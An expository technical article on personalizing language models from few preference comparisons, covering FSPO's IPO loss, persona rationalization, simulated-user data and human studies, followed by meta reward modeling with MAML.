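FSPO uses this sampling scheme in two training stages, each with a different loss. In the first stage, few-shot supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the support set and the new prompt and learns to write the preferred response by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, S_u)$. This loss does not use the rejected response. The first stage familiarizes the model with the prompt format and the kind of text in the dataset, but it teaches preferences weakly. Two responses to the same question often share much of their wording and content, so raising the probability of one can also raise the probability of the other.

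The second stage starts from the resulting checkpoint and applies a loss that contrasts the two responses. Each stage makes one pass through the data, and an experiment took eight hours on eight A100 GPUs. Singh and colleagues also use few-shot supervised fine-tuning alone as a baseline. They label it "GPO" in one of their tables because it uses that method's maximum-likelihood objective, but it fine-tunes the language model and lacks GPO's separate transformer. The comparison therefore measures what the contrastive stage adds, but doesn't test GPO's own design.

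### The IPO loss

For the second stage, FSPO can use the DPO loss, but Singh and colleagues mainly use identity preference optimization (IPO). Define

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

where the formula, as in the paper, leaves out the support set that the policy receives along with $x$. The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. At $h = 0$, the ratio of the two probabilities is the same as in the reference model. The loss is

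$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5. At that target, the probability ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one is $e^5 \approx 148$ times what it is under the reference model. The loss is symmetric around the target, so $h = 0$ and $h = 10$ both give a loss of 25.

The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, has no such stopping point. It falls from 0.47 at $h = 5$ to 0.007 at $h = 50$ and keeps falling. If a person's recorded choices always favor one response, no finite $h$ minimizes the loss, and the model can drift far from the reference for ever smaller gains. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed IPO to address this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their analysis, DPO may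 produce policies that always give the same answer because dropping the separate reward model removes a source of regularization. Personal data is prone to this problem because a user usually labels a given pair only once, so every preference looks certain.

The target of $1/(2\beta)$ comes from the objective behind the loss. The policy should win as often as possible against responses from some fixed source $\mu$, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from the reference model. The name refers to the identity function: this objective uses the probability of winning as it stands, while the wider family that *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes allows transformations of it. The best policy is

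$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the probability that the user prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $\mu$. Taking logarithms and subtracting for two responses gives

$$h = \frac{p(y^+ \succ \mu) - p(y^- \succ \mu)}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\mu$ produces each of the two responses half the time and the user always prefers $y^+$. If a tie counts as half a win, $y^+$ has a $\tfrac34$ probability of beating a response drawn from $\mu$, and $y^-$ has a $\tfrac14$ probability. The difference is $\tfrac12$, and dividing it by $\beta$ gives the target, $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$.

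In practice, the target is larger than 5. Singh and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and recommend 0.005, for which $h$ should reach 100. Because $h$ adds up over every token of both responses, modest changes per token are enough to reach this target. For two responses of 250 words, or about 330 tokens each, $h$ reaches about 100 if each token of the preferred response becomes 16% more likely and each token of the rejected one 14% less likely.

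### Two users with opposite labels

The loss shows why FSPO gives a model a reason to read the examples. Let user 1 prefer response A and user 2 prefer response B, and let $h$ now stand for the model's shift toward A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two losses are $(h-5)^2$ and $(-h-5)^2$, which add up to

$$2h^2 + 50$$

A model that ignores the support set has to use the same $h$ for both users. The best shared value is $h = 0$, which gives a loss of 25 for each user. Setting $h = 5$ would reduce user 1's loss to zero but raise user 2's to 100, doubling the average. A model that uses the support set can set $h = 5$ for user 1 and $h = -5$ for user 2, reducing both losses to zero.

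Real support sets often leave some doubt about which kind of user made the choices. If the examples imply a probability $p$ that the user prefers A, the expected loss is smallest at $h = 5(2p-1)$, where it equals $100\,p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, the best shift is 4 and the expected loss is 9. At $p = 0.6$, the best shift is 1 and the expected loss is 24, hardly better than the 25 with no shift. The best shift therefore shrinks as the doubt grows, and weakly informative examples contribute little to training.

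### Does the reference model see the examples?

The figure of 25 assumes that the reference model treats the two users alike, which holds if it doesn't receive their examples or receives them but doesn't use them. Singh and colleagues don't say explicitly whether it receives them. They write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ without a support set in their formula, but they also leave the support set out of the policy's notation, and the policy certainly receives one.

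Other parts of the paper suggest that the reference model does receive the examples. Singh and colleagues define the reference model in general as the product of supervised fine-tuning. In FSPO, that stage is few-shot, so the reference is very probably the first-stage checkpoint, which was trained to answer with examples in its prompt. Standard code for this type of loss also gives the same input to the reference model and the model being trained.

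If the reference reads the examples, the policy and the reference are identical at the start of the second stage, so $h = 0$ and the loss is 25 on every comparison, including those that the model already predicts well. Personalization from the first stage doesn't count toward the target. A policy that ignored the examples would do worse than 25. For example, if the reference already favors each user's preferred response by 2 on the log scale, a policy that favors neither response would have $h = -2$ for both users and a loss of $(-2-5)^2 = 49$ on each. If the reference were given only the question, the first stage's personalization would count toward the target, but any adaptation to the user would also count as drift from the reference. A policy that reads the examples can reach zero loss in either case.

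### A reward model that can write

The trained model contains a personal reward function in the implicit form that DPO introduced:

$$r(x, y \mid S_u) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, S_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

with the support set added to the reference's input if the reference reads it. To score a response, one runs both models on it. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response is $\beta h$, which equals $\tfrac12$ at the target for any $\beta$. This is the difference between the two winning probabilities in the derivation above, so one should not convert it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which would turn a gap of $\tfrac12$ into a 62% chance of being chosen.

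FSPO needs only the policy to write a response. The user's comparisons and a new question go into the prompt, and the model generates an answer. Conventional RLHF would need a separate round of reinforcement learning, and with personal rewards the policy would have to learn to act on many users' rewards. Singh and colleagues note that this kind of training is unstable and that sampling responses throughout it takes a lot of computation. IPO avoids both problems because its best policy has the explicit form given above. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) treats IPO as the RLHF objective with a special reward that allows the same substitution DPO uses. FSPO also avoids ranking many candidate responses, as Zhao and colleagues proposed for GPO.

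However, a policy can have exactly the right reward gap for a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows why. IPO trains the policy's log-ratio for a pair to equal the reference's log-ratio plus a fixed margin. If the reference favors the rejected response by 8 on the log scale and the margin is 5, a policy with zero loss still favors it by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. With $\beta = 0.005$, the margin is 100, which is enough to reverse all but very strong initial preferences for the rejected response. This is a practical reason to use a small $\beta$ when the aim is personalized text. The distinction also affects how accuracy is measured. When Singh and colleagues test FSPO as a reward model, they compare the log-likelihoods of the two responses, which tests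 the policy's ranking rather than its reward gap.

RLHF relies on a reward model to correctly judge new text that the policy writes during training. FSPO avoids this by learning from stored responses, most of which came from other models. But because the loss is never computed on the trained model's own answers, training would not correct a flaw that appears only in those answers.

### Writing a description of the user first

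User description rationalization (RAT) makes the model put its inference about the user into words. In the procedure described so far, that inference happens inside the network, where nobody can inspect it. With RAT, the model reads the comparisons and writes a persona, a short description of the person who made them. It then answers the new question with the comparisons, the question and its own description in the prompt. Singh and colleagues think this helps because the model uses more computation to work out what the user wants, and because it can treat the description much like an instruction, which chat models are already trained to follow.

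The model learns to describe users the same way it learns to answer, from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. For each training user, it writes several descriptions based on the support set. In each pair, the description closer in meaning to the user's true description is preferred and the other is rejected, and the IPO loss applies with the support set as the prompt. Because the model wrote these descriptions, this part of the training corrects its own output. The 2025 version by Singh and colleagues, which called the technique a chain of thought, used a single description per user in its training algorithm. The true description serves as the standard because open-ended requests have no rule for checking the final answer, as mathematics problems can.

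RAT therefore requires something that the rest of FSPO doesn't, a true description of every training user. Simulated users come with one because researchers create each of them from a written persona, but real people who only choose the better of two responses don't provide one. PRISM participants also filled in a survey, but Singh and colleagues consider even those answers too sparse for judging personalized responses. Developers could ask users for profiles, though people may leave out tastes that their choices would reveal. After training, a new user needs to supply only comparisons, so a model that learned RAT from simulated users can still write a description of a real one.

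Closeness to the true persona is also an imperfect target. One of the true personas is a 53-year-old woman in North America who writes a popular travel blog, likes spontaneous adventures, cares about long-term financial security and enjoys shows with dark humor. Eight choices between recommendations are unlikely to reveal all of this, so one description may come closer than another because it happened to guess an age or a hobby. Over many users, this rewards the model for describing the typical person who makes such choices, which can be useful but can also be a stereotype.

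For this woman, the model described someone who values human connection, nature and personal growth over technology and material wealth. It then answered her question about volunteering by suggesting community gardens, nature reserves, animal shelters and local festivals. Singh and colleagues judge that the description matches her qualitatively. The description captures her interest in meeting people and in responsible choices, but it omits the travel blog, and none of the suggested activities involves travel. It also refers to house swapping as the user's own suggestion. Under FSPO's format, a user only chooses between ready-made responses, so the model seems to have treated the text of a response she chose as her own words.

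RAT as described keeps the comparisons in the prompt and adds the description to them, which makes the prompt longer. Singh and colleagues raise the option of discarding the comparisons once the system has the description, which would save space. Eight comparisons, each with a question and two 250-word responses, come to more than 4,000 words, whereas the description above takes about 170. However, all the system's information about the user would then have to fit into a paragraph, a bottleneck much like VPL's vector $z$, and the model would receive prompts of a kind that it did not see in training.

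Caching is simpler because the description depends on the user's comparisons, not on the next question, so the system can write it once and reuse it until the user makes new choices. A server could also store the model's internal state after it has read the comparisons, but that state takes far more memory than a paragraph of text and becomes useless when the developers replace the model. The description works with any model that reads English, and developers can instruct the system to leave out identifying details.

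People can also read a description, unlike VPL's vector or a network's activations. The woman in the example could see that the model had missed her love of travel and add it. It is uncertain how much the correction would change later answers while the comparisons stay in the prompt, because the model could still infer its old picture of her from them.

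## FSPO: the simulated users and the results with real people

FSPO trains on many labeled comparisons from each user, and Singh and colleagues knew of no suitable public dataset from real people. PRISM comes closest, but some of its prompts concern wars or conspiracy theories, and the researchers wanted everyday requests that people bring to an assistant, such as what to do with a free weekend. They therefore used language models to simulate the users and produced about 1.38 million comparisons, none of them labeled by a person.

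FSPO's training on simulated users follows a robotics technique called domain randomization. Engineers train a robot's controller in many simulated worlds with randomly varied properties, such as friction or lighting, hoping that the real world will fall within the range. Singh and colleagues treat each simulated user as one such world. But a robot simulator can rely on known physics, and no comparable theory explains how tastes vary from person to person, so much depends on how the researchers build the users.

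### Three tasks

In the Reviews task, the model reviews films, TV shows, anime and books. Simulated users differ in whether they like positive or negative reviews and short or long ones. Training uses four users with one trait each: positive, negative, concise and verbose. The test adds "interpolated" users who combine two traits, such as concise and negative.

ELIX stands for "Explain Like I'm X", after a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old. In the easy version, users have one of five education levels, from elementary school to expert, and ask questions such as how beaches form. The hard version has 550 users whose knowledge differs by subject, so a doctoral student in computer science may need a simpler explanation of biology than an undergraduate biologist. Study participants recruited through Prolific wrote the first questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote more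 like them.

Roleplay covers general questions and is the task used in the study with real people. A language model writes 30 personas for each of 50 combinations of age, gender and region, or 1,500 in total. Some questions could come from anyone, and others relate to a trait, such as a question about retirement from an elderly person. *Persona-Pruner* (2026), which reuses some of these personas, reports 420 persona descriptions in the dataset, so the public release may contain only part of the full set.

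| Task | What distinguishes the users | Simulated users | Training and development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Sentiment and length | 4, plus combinations | 130,000 | 32,400 |
| ELIX-easy | Education level | 5 | 235,000 | 26,100 |
| ELIX-hard | Expertise in each subject | 550 | 267,000 | 267,000 |
| Roleplay | A written persona | 1,500 | 362,000 | 58,200 |

### Responses that differ in substance

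A comparison reveals little about a user if both responses give the same advice, and a small chat model asked the same question ten times tends to give ten similar answers. To vary the answers for Reviews and ELIX, Singh and colleagues asked the model to answer for a randomly chosen persona, which they call persona steering. This worked poorly for Roleplay because the early personas were so vague that the answers were still similar.

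For Roleplay, Singh and colleagues used view conditioning instead. The model first lists several viewpoints on a question and then writes a separate response from each. If the question is how to learn to cook a delicious meal, the viewpoints might be watching a video, using a recipe book and taking a class. The researchers also drew responses from several model families, including models more than twenty times the size of the one they were training.

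To check the effect, they took 100 Roleplay questions with ten responses each and used an embedding model to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Llama 3.2 3B on its own averaged 0.96 with predictable word choice and 0.94 with more random word choice. Persona steering reached 0.81, view conditioning 0.78, and view conditioning with several models 0.71. Nearly all of the variety therefore came from asking for different content. The scores don't show whether the differences matter to people, since a change of topic lowers the score whether or not anyone has a preference about it.

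### Personas that settle the choice

GPT-4o labels the comparisons. It receives a persona, a question and two responses, and picks the response the persona would prefer. Singh and colleagues found that choosing between two responses gave more reliable labels than scoring against a rubric. They told the labeler to ignore length, because many responses had to be short to fit into the model's input.

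A short persona often doesn't determine which response a user would prefer. If it doesn't mention food, GPT-4o might choose a vegan cake recipe in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next, and no model could learn to predict those choices. The researchers therefore refine each persona on a set of questions. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o labels the preferred one if the persona gives enough information. Otherwise, it picks one at random and adds a sentence to the persona that would lead a later labeler to the same choice. GPT-4o then relabels that user's comparisons using the finished persona.

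In the paper's example, the persona starts as a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals and often wears traditional dress to them. She asks how to start a career in digital marketing. One response suggests practical work for small businesses and non-profits, and the other suggests building a personal website. Refinement adds that she prefers hands-on experiences and connecting with local communities, which suggests she would prefer the first response.

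Singh and colleagues measured the effect by the entropy of the labels. They had GPT-4o label the same comparison ten times with some randomness in its output. The entropy would be 0.69 nats if it chose each response half the time, and zero if it always chose the same one. Refinement lowered the entropy from 0.64 to 0.13. For a single pair, this means GPT-4o went from choosing the same response about two times in three to choosing it 97% of the time. A drop like this is expected, since refinement writes the missing reasons into the persona. The simulated users became consistent, but real people may be much less so.

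The labeler also labels every pair twice, with the response order swapped, because language models often favor a response for its position. Singh and colleagues discard the pair if the choice changes. They apply the same rule when they compute win rates, which removes many near-ties from the results. For example, if the judge is consistent on 80% of pairs and a method wins 80% of those, its win rate is 80%, but counting the discarded pairs as ties would lower it to 74%.

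As a last control, Singh and colleagues calculated how often pairs of users made different choices and regenerated data when the disagreement was too high. They did this because meta-learning transfers what it learned from one user to another, which requires some overlap in taste. However, overlap also helps a pooled model, because it can learn any choice that users share without knowing who is asking.

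### Roleplay: how much comes from knowing the user

GPT-4o also judges the finished models. It receives the user's persona, a question and two responses, one from the method under test and one from the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, which gets no information about the user. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the method wins, so the base model scores 50% by definition. Singh and colleagues drew several support sets for each user and averaged the results. Both the users and the questions were new to the model.

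| Method | What it knows about the user | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot fine-tuning | Comparisons | 62.8% |
| Few-shot prompting | Comparisons | 63.2% |
| VPL | Comparisons | 67.3% |
| IPO on pooled data | Nothing | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Comparisons | 82.6% |
| FSPO with RAT | Comparisons | 90.3% |
| Base model with the true persona | The full persona | 90.9% |

The paper describes the 82.6% win rate as a result on "1500 real users", but this is a slip, since the abstract describes the users as synthetic. Using the DPO loss instead of IPO gave a similar win rate, 81.3%. Rewards-in-Context, a method that steers a model by writing target scores for several qualities into its prompt, reached only 53.3%.

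The most informative comparison is with IPO on pooled data, which produces a model that gives everyone the same kind of answer. This model still beat all three baselines that receive the user's comparisons. Its win rate was 72.4%, compared with 82.6% for FSPO and 50% for the base model, so it achieved more than two thirds of FSPO's gain. Training on preferences evidently taught the model to write answers that GPT-4o prefers for almost any persona, perhaps because much of the training text came from larger models or because the simulated users share many tastes.

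The remaining 10.2 points come from knowing the user. Singh and colleagues report no head-to-head comparison of FSPO and pooled IPO, but treating the win rates as Bradley–Terry probabilities gives an estimate. The odds of beating the base model are 4.75 to 1 for FSPO and 2.62 to 1 for pooled IPO, so FSPO would win about 64% of matchups between them, which is still a sizable gain from eight comparisons.

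RAT, in which the model first writes a description of the user, closes nearly all of the gap to the base model that receives the true persona. Singh and colleagues conclude that RAT effectively recovers the persona, but the result could arise without this because the two models also differ in training. The base model has not been trained on Roleplay, while the RAT model has learned the style that gives pooled IPO its 72.4%. A model with both the training and the true persona might do better than either. The judge is also given the persona, so it may rate an answer as personal because it names values found there, even if the advice is ordinary.

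### How many examples FSPO needs

Two ablations, each varying one factor, show how the Roleplay win rate depends on the amount of data. The win rate was 65.7% with one example per user, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. It was 70.1% with 10% of each training user's comparisons, 69.5% with 25%, 78.3% with half and 82.6% with all of them. Singh and colleagues describe both series as increasing monotonically, but the second dips slightly between 10% and 25%.

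With four examples or fewer, FSPO did no better than the pooled model, which scored 72.4% without knowing anything about the user. The same was true when FSPO trained on a quarter of the data. Its advantage appeared only between four and eight examples, where its win rate rose by 10.5 points after earlier gains of 3.6 and 2.8. Each further example would normally add less than the one before. Perhaps the researchers had tuned the training for eight examples, which would have put the shorter support sets at a disadvantage. It would take repeated training runs to tell.

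### ELIX and Reviews

On ELIX, FSPO beat the base model in 97.8% of comparisons in the easy version and 91.8% in the hard one. Few-shot prompting won 92.4% and 81.4%, and few-shot fine-tuning won 91.2% and 82.9%. A person's level of education is easy to infer from the explanations they prefer, and a model without fine-tuning can imitate those explanations. When an elementary school student asks about thermostats, FSPO compares them to superheroes that help control the temperature at home. The hard version leaves more to infer, and FSPO led the better baseline by 8.9 points on it. Singh and colleagues report no pooled IPO result for ELIX or Reviews, so it is unknown how much of the gain on these tasks depends on the user.

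Reviews tests whether the model can handle a new combination of known tastes.

| Method | Four training users, 4 examples | Four training users, 8 examples | Combined users, 4 examples | Combined users, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 66.6% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | 66.5% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| FSPO | 78.4% | 80.4% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| FSPO with RAT | – | 92.3% | – | 84.6% |

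With eight examples, FSPO led few-shot fine-tuning by 14.8 points on the users from training but by only 2.9 on the combined users. With four examples, it led by 11.9 points on the users from training and 5.2 on the combined ones. Domain randomization assumes that a real person lies between the simulated ones, so it depends on this kind of interpolation. Four users are very few for meta-learning, and a model could learn to recognize each of them without learning how tastes combine. This is less likely with the 1,500 Roleplay personas. RAT held up much better on the combined users, perhaps because it is as easy to name two traits in a sentence as one.

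The sample reviews also include an error that a style judge might miss. Asked to review *The Dark Knight* for a user who likes long, negative reviews, FSPO produced a furious review of the sequel, *The Dark Knight Rises*, including complaints about a villain who appears only in that film.

### The study with real people

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between two responses to each of nine questions, and these choices became FSPO's support set. For each of eleven new questions, the participant then saw one response from FSPO and one from a baseline, in random order, and picked the response they preferred.

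With real people, FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the base model. It won 72.3% against a supervised model that had learned to write the varied responses in the Roleplay data but received no information about the user. The win rate against the base model was 14.4 points lower than with simulated users, though the conditions differed in several ways. Its margin above 50% was still more than half as large as with simulated users.

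The paper supports this with a binomial test, which gives a probability of about 6 in a billion for such a result if FSPO were no better than its baseline. The test assumes that all answers are independent, but eleven answers from one person are not, since someone who likes FSPO's general style may choose it repeatedly. The number of answers is also unclear from the reported figures. The margin of 1.93 points on the first win rate is about the standard error for 550 independent answers (50 people times 11 questions), whereas the p-value is consistent with roughly 250. Each participant may have compared FSPO with only one of the two baselines.

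The conclusion that people preferred FSPO to the base model doesn't depend on this. In the extreme case, each person's eleven answers would all repeat one choice. The standard error would then be about 7 points if all 50 people had judged the base model, and 68.2% would still be two and a half standard errors above an even split. The true uncertainty is probably between this extreme and the published margin.

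A more serious gap is the choice of baselines. The study with real people omits few-shot prompting, so we can't tell whether participants would have been just as happy with an ordinary model that had their nine choices in its prompt. It also omits pooled IPO, which beat the base model 72.4% of the time with simulated users, more often than FSPO did with real people. The two percentages come from different judges, so one can't subtract them, but they leave open the possibility that participants liked FSPO mainly because preference training had made its answers better for everyone. The supervised baseline rules out a narrower explanation, that imitating the dataset's text was enough. A direct test would show people two FSPO responses, one based on their own choices and one based on another participant's.

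Singh and colleagues also controlled much of what participants saw. They prompted the base model to keep its answers to about 250 words, the average for FSPO, and to write in paragraphs without markdown. They made sure that both responses offered the same number of viewpoints, because many people seem to prefer a direct answer. These controls make the comparison fairer, since readers often favor longer or better formatted text regardless of content, but they also remove differences in length and layout that real users may care about a lot. The researchers chose the questions, using each participant's age group, continent and gender to select them, and avoided questions of value. They call the study preliminary and list these controls among its limitations.

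### A larger study that has the missing baselines

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a different personalization method with pooled training, using real people. They invited back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four anonymous models side by side: an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences, a version that had also learned a vector for each user, and a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. The user vectors were trained on each person's own ratings, so the study tested users seen in training and involved no few-shot adaptation.

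After seeing one response from each model, people chose the personalized model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled one in 28.5%, the ordinary one in 22.0% and the prompted one in 17.7%. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the personalized model 5.8 points above the ordinary one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Pooled training produced three quarters of the gain, close to the two thirds in FSPO's simulated results. The 1.5-point difference between the personalized and pooled models was statistically significant but small.

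Response length partly explains these results. The two trained models wrote longer answers, and every extra 100 characters in the opening response raised the odds of being chosen by 57%. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost more of its advantage than the personalized one, so personalization may matter more than the raw ratings suggest. The prompted model wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of its poor results. Kirk and colleagues add that they used small open models and unoptimized prompts, and that prompting probably works better with frontier models.

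These results don't carry over directly to FSPO, which takes a new user's choices as input and was trained on a far larger set of comparisons. But they show that a pooled model can be hard to beat with real people, so the lack of one in FSPO's human study matters more.

### GPT-4o as author, labeler and judge

In Roleplay, GPT-4o wrote the questions, refined the personas, labeled the training comparisons and judged the test comparisons. FSPO was trained to give answers that GPT-4o would choose for a given persona, and the test counted how often GPT-4o chose them. If GPT-4o's labels misrepresent what some kind of person likes, FSPO learns the error and scores well for it. The pooled IPO model was trained on the same labels, so its result shows how well a model can score by learning GPT-4o's general preferences. The plain prompted model had no such training, which put it at a disadvantage.

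Only the human study avoids this circularity. Other work on personalization has found that testing with real people matters. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), an online study of personalized research assistants, reports that real users noticed errors that judging models had missed, and recommends treating simulated benchmarks as preliminary tests. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared how well models extract a user's attributes from real and synthetic conversations. Judges found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes in the real conversations. These findings are a particular concern for RAT, which Singh and colleagues trained and scored on simulated users.

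Singh and colleagues give practical reasons for using synthetic data. A company launching a new feature has no record of its users' preferences, so it can start with a simulated dataset and later supplement or replace it with real comparisons. In medicine or banking, collecting detailed personal data may be unwise. These are good reasons to begin with simulated users, even if they are poor evidence of how well the finished system works.

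### The objection about stereotypes

Building a persona from age, gender and region can lead the model to fill in the rest from stereotypes. Some examples in the paper show how this could happen. One suggests a video for a younger, more tech-savvy person who wants to learn to cook, and says a recipe book or a class may suit an older one. Another describes a woman from Asia who wears traditional dress and values her local community. A model trained on many such users may learn to guess a person's age or background from a few choices and then answer with what GPT-4o associates with such people. Singh and colleagues cite *Marked Personas* as their source for persona steering, a 2023 paper about measuring stereotypes in the text that models write from such prompts.

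The FSPO paper responds to the objection in an appendix. When GPT-4o finds a persona too vague to settle a choice, it picks at random, and the choice goes into the persona's description. In principle, then, the final persona can match any pattern of answers, including ones the language model would never have thought of. Asking for several viewpoints on each question also produces options beyond the most typical one.

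The reply works better for some choices than for others. Random picks happen only if GPT-4o classifies the description as insufficient, and a stereotype makes the description seem sufficient. If GPT-4o associates elderly men with preferring recipe books to videos, it labels the pair accordingly instead of at random. The published example of refinement also changes the original description little, because a taste for local communities fits a woman who goes to local festivals.

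Randomness also produces odd simulated users. The travel blogger whose persona RAT tried to recover cares about financial security but is also interested in living in a van, worries about fast food, and puts well-being ahead of being fully informed. A real person could have all these traits, but people's tastes tend to go together for reasons such as income, upbringing or health, and independent coin flips can't reproduce those connections. The connections matter for learning from few examples, since a model can only predict an unseen taste from a known one if the two are related. The added sentences do help with related questions, because someone who prefers hands-on experiences will probably want them in more than one area of life.

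One could measure the problem by marking which preferences fit a stereotype and reporting their results separately. PersonaMem-v2, a later dataset of 1,000 synthetic personas, labels each preference as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical, neutral, or related to health or therapy, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). FSPO's results have no such breakdown, so the average of 68.2% over 50 people could hide a much lower figure for those whose tastes are unusual for their age or region.

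### How well simulated users predict real ones

Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving every participant in their experiment a simulated twin. They prompted GPT-4o with the person's demographics, description of how an AI should behave, and statement of values. In one version, the twin read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them. The researchers used 1,855 matched trials from 497 people.

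In aggregate, the twins ranked the models much as people did. The estimated strengths of the four models correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from human rankings, although a correlation over four points can be high even when small differences are wrong. The simulated users' rankings thus reflected the benefit of preference training. However, the twins that read the human conversations reversed the top two models, placing the pooled model above the personalized one, and the small difference between those two is what shows whether personalization adds anything.

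The twins were much weaker at predicting individual preferences. They named the person's favorite model in 40.1% of trials after reading that person's conversations and in 32.3% after holding their own conversations, where guessing would give 25%. When Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the explicit ranking from the same trial, the favorites matched 68.8% of the time. That is a more realistic ceiling for the twins than 100%, because people's own answers were not perfectly consistent.

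The twins also had a strong position bias. In the version with their own conversations, they ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Singh and colleagues' swapped-order check addresses this bias but not the twins' lack of variety. Their conversations resembled one another far more than real people's did, especially on emotional well-being, and they tended toward familiar debates such as remote work, while people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

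Kirk and colleagues used a simple form of simulation and say that newer methods may do better. Adding detail to the personas does not always help. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, a 2026 study of simulated preferences in design, found that detailed personas based on the original participants did not systematically improve on generic personas with no features. On privacy, *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that models without persona information assume an average user's attitude and predict poorly for people who are more restrictive.

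Real choices may be a better basis for simulating users than descriptions. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators and had language models predict each annotator's new judgments from one to eight earlier ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 points over a generic judge. The gains were largest when the examples included the annotator's spoken explanation of each choice, which FSPO's labels leave out. The annotators could also declare a tie, whereas FSPO's simulated users must always choose one response. Annotators whose judgments diverged from the consensus were harder to predict, and a pooled model serves such people worst.

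## Meta reward modeling: learning a starting point for gradient steps

GPO, VPL and FSPO adapt to a new user without changing any weights. Meta reward modeling (MRM), which Cai and colleagues released in January 2026, instead takes a gradient step on the user's comparisons and keeps the updated model as their reward model. It uses MAML to learn a starting point from which one step should be enough.

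### The two updates in MAML

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), Finn, Abbeel and Levine start from a model with parameters $\theta$ and a collection of tasks. For each task $i$, the inner loop takes a gradient step on the support set $S_i$:

$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; S_i)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The outer loop measures how well the adapted parameters do on the query sets and changes the starting parameters accordingly:

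$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L(\theta_i; Q_i)$$

MAML computes the outer loss at the adapted parameters $\theta_i$ but updates the starting point $\theta$. Pooled training optimizes parameters to suit all tasks without further adaptation, whereas MAML can produce a starting point that suits none of them if a single gradient step improves it a lot.

Moving the starting point also changes the step that follows, and the chain rule accounts for this:

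$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i; Q_i) = (I - \alpha H_i)\, \nabla L(\theta_i; Q_i)$$

$H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss, and the gradient on the right is evaluated at $\theta_i$. Finn, Abbeel and Levine describe this calculation as "a gradient through a gradient". It makes MAML computationally demanding for large networks, which is one reason to adapt only a few parameters.

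### An earlier use in robotics

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) applied MAML to preferences before anyone used it for language model rewards. The tasks were for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pushing a block. A person or a simulated teacher compared two short clips of the arm moving, and the Bradley–Terry formula was applied to each clip's total reward.

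Hejna and Sadigh trained the starting reward model on ten earlier tasks and tested it on six new ones from Meta-World, a simulated robotics benchmark. An earlier method, PEBBLE, needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. They cut the feedback for each task by a factor of 20 and still reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks. The labels in these tests came from the simulator's true reward, though they also trained policies with human users and tried the method on a real robot arm.

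The comparisons arrived in rounds while the robot was learning. After each round, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to its meta-trained starting point and adapted it again to all the comparisons so far. This worked better than continuing to train the model from round to round. The same choice between resetting and continuing would arise for a personalized assistant that keeps collecting a user's preferences.

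Robot tasks suit MAML well. The reward for opening a door differs greatly from the reward for pushing a block, so adaptation can help a lot, and a simulator can supply as many consistent labels as the researchers want. Personalizing a language model is a less favorable case because two people judging summaries of the same post may mostly agree, and an ordinary user of an assistant will supply only a few comparisons.

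### A reward with two adjustable weights

MRM restricts the inner loop to very few parameters. A user's reward is a weighted sum of $K$ basis reward functions that all users share:

$$r_{w}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

This form comes from LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, and assumes that a few basis functions can represent most people's tastes. LoRe fits each person's weights to that person's data, while MRM learns common starting weights $w_0$ and adjusts them slightly for each person.

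Cai and colleagues use two basis functions. A frozen copy of Skywork-Reward, an open reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers. In their released code, a small trainable layer turns these numbers into two basis scores. The layer and the two starting weights have about 8,200 trainable parameters in total.

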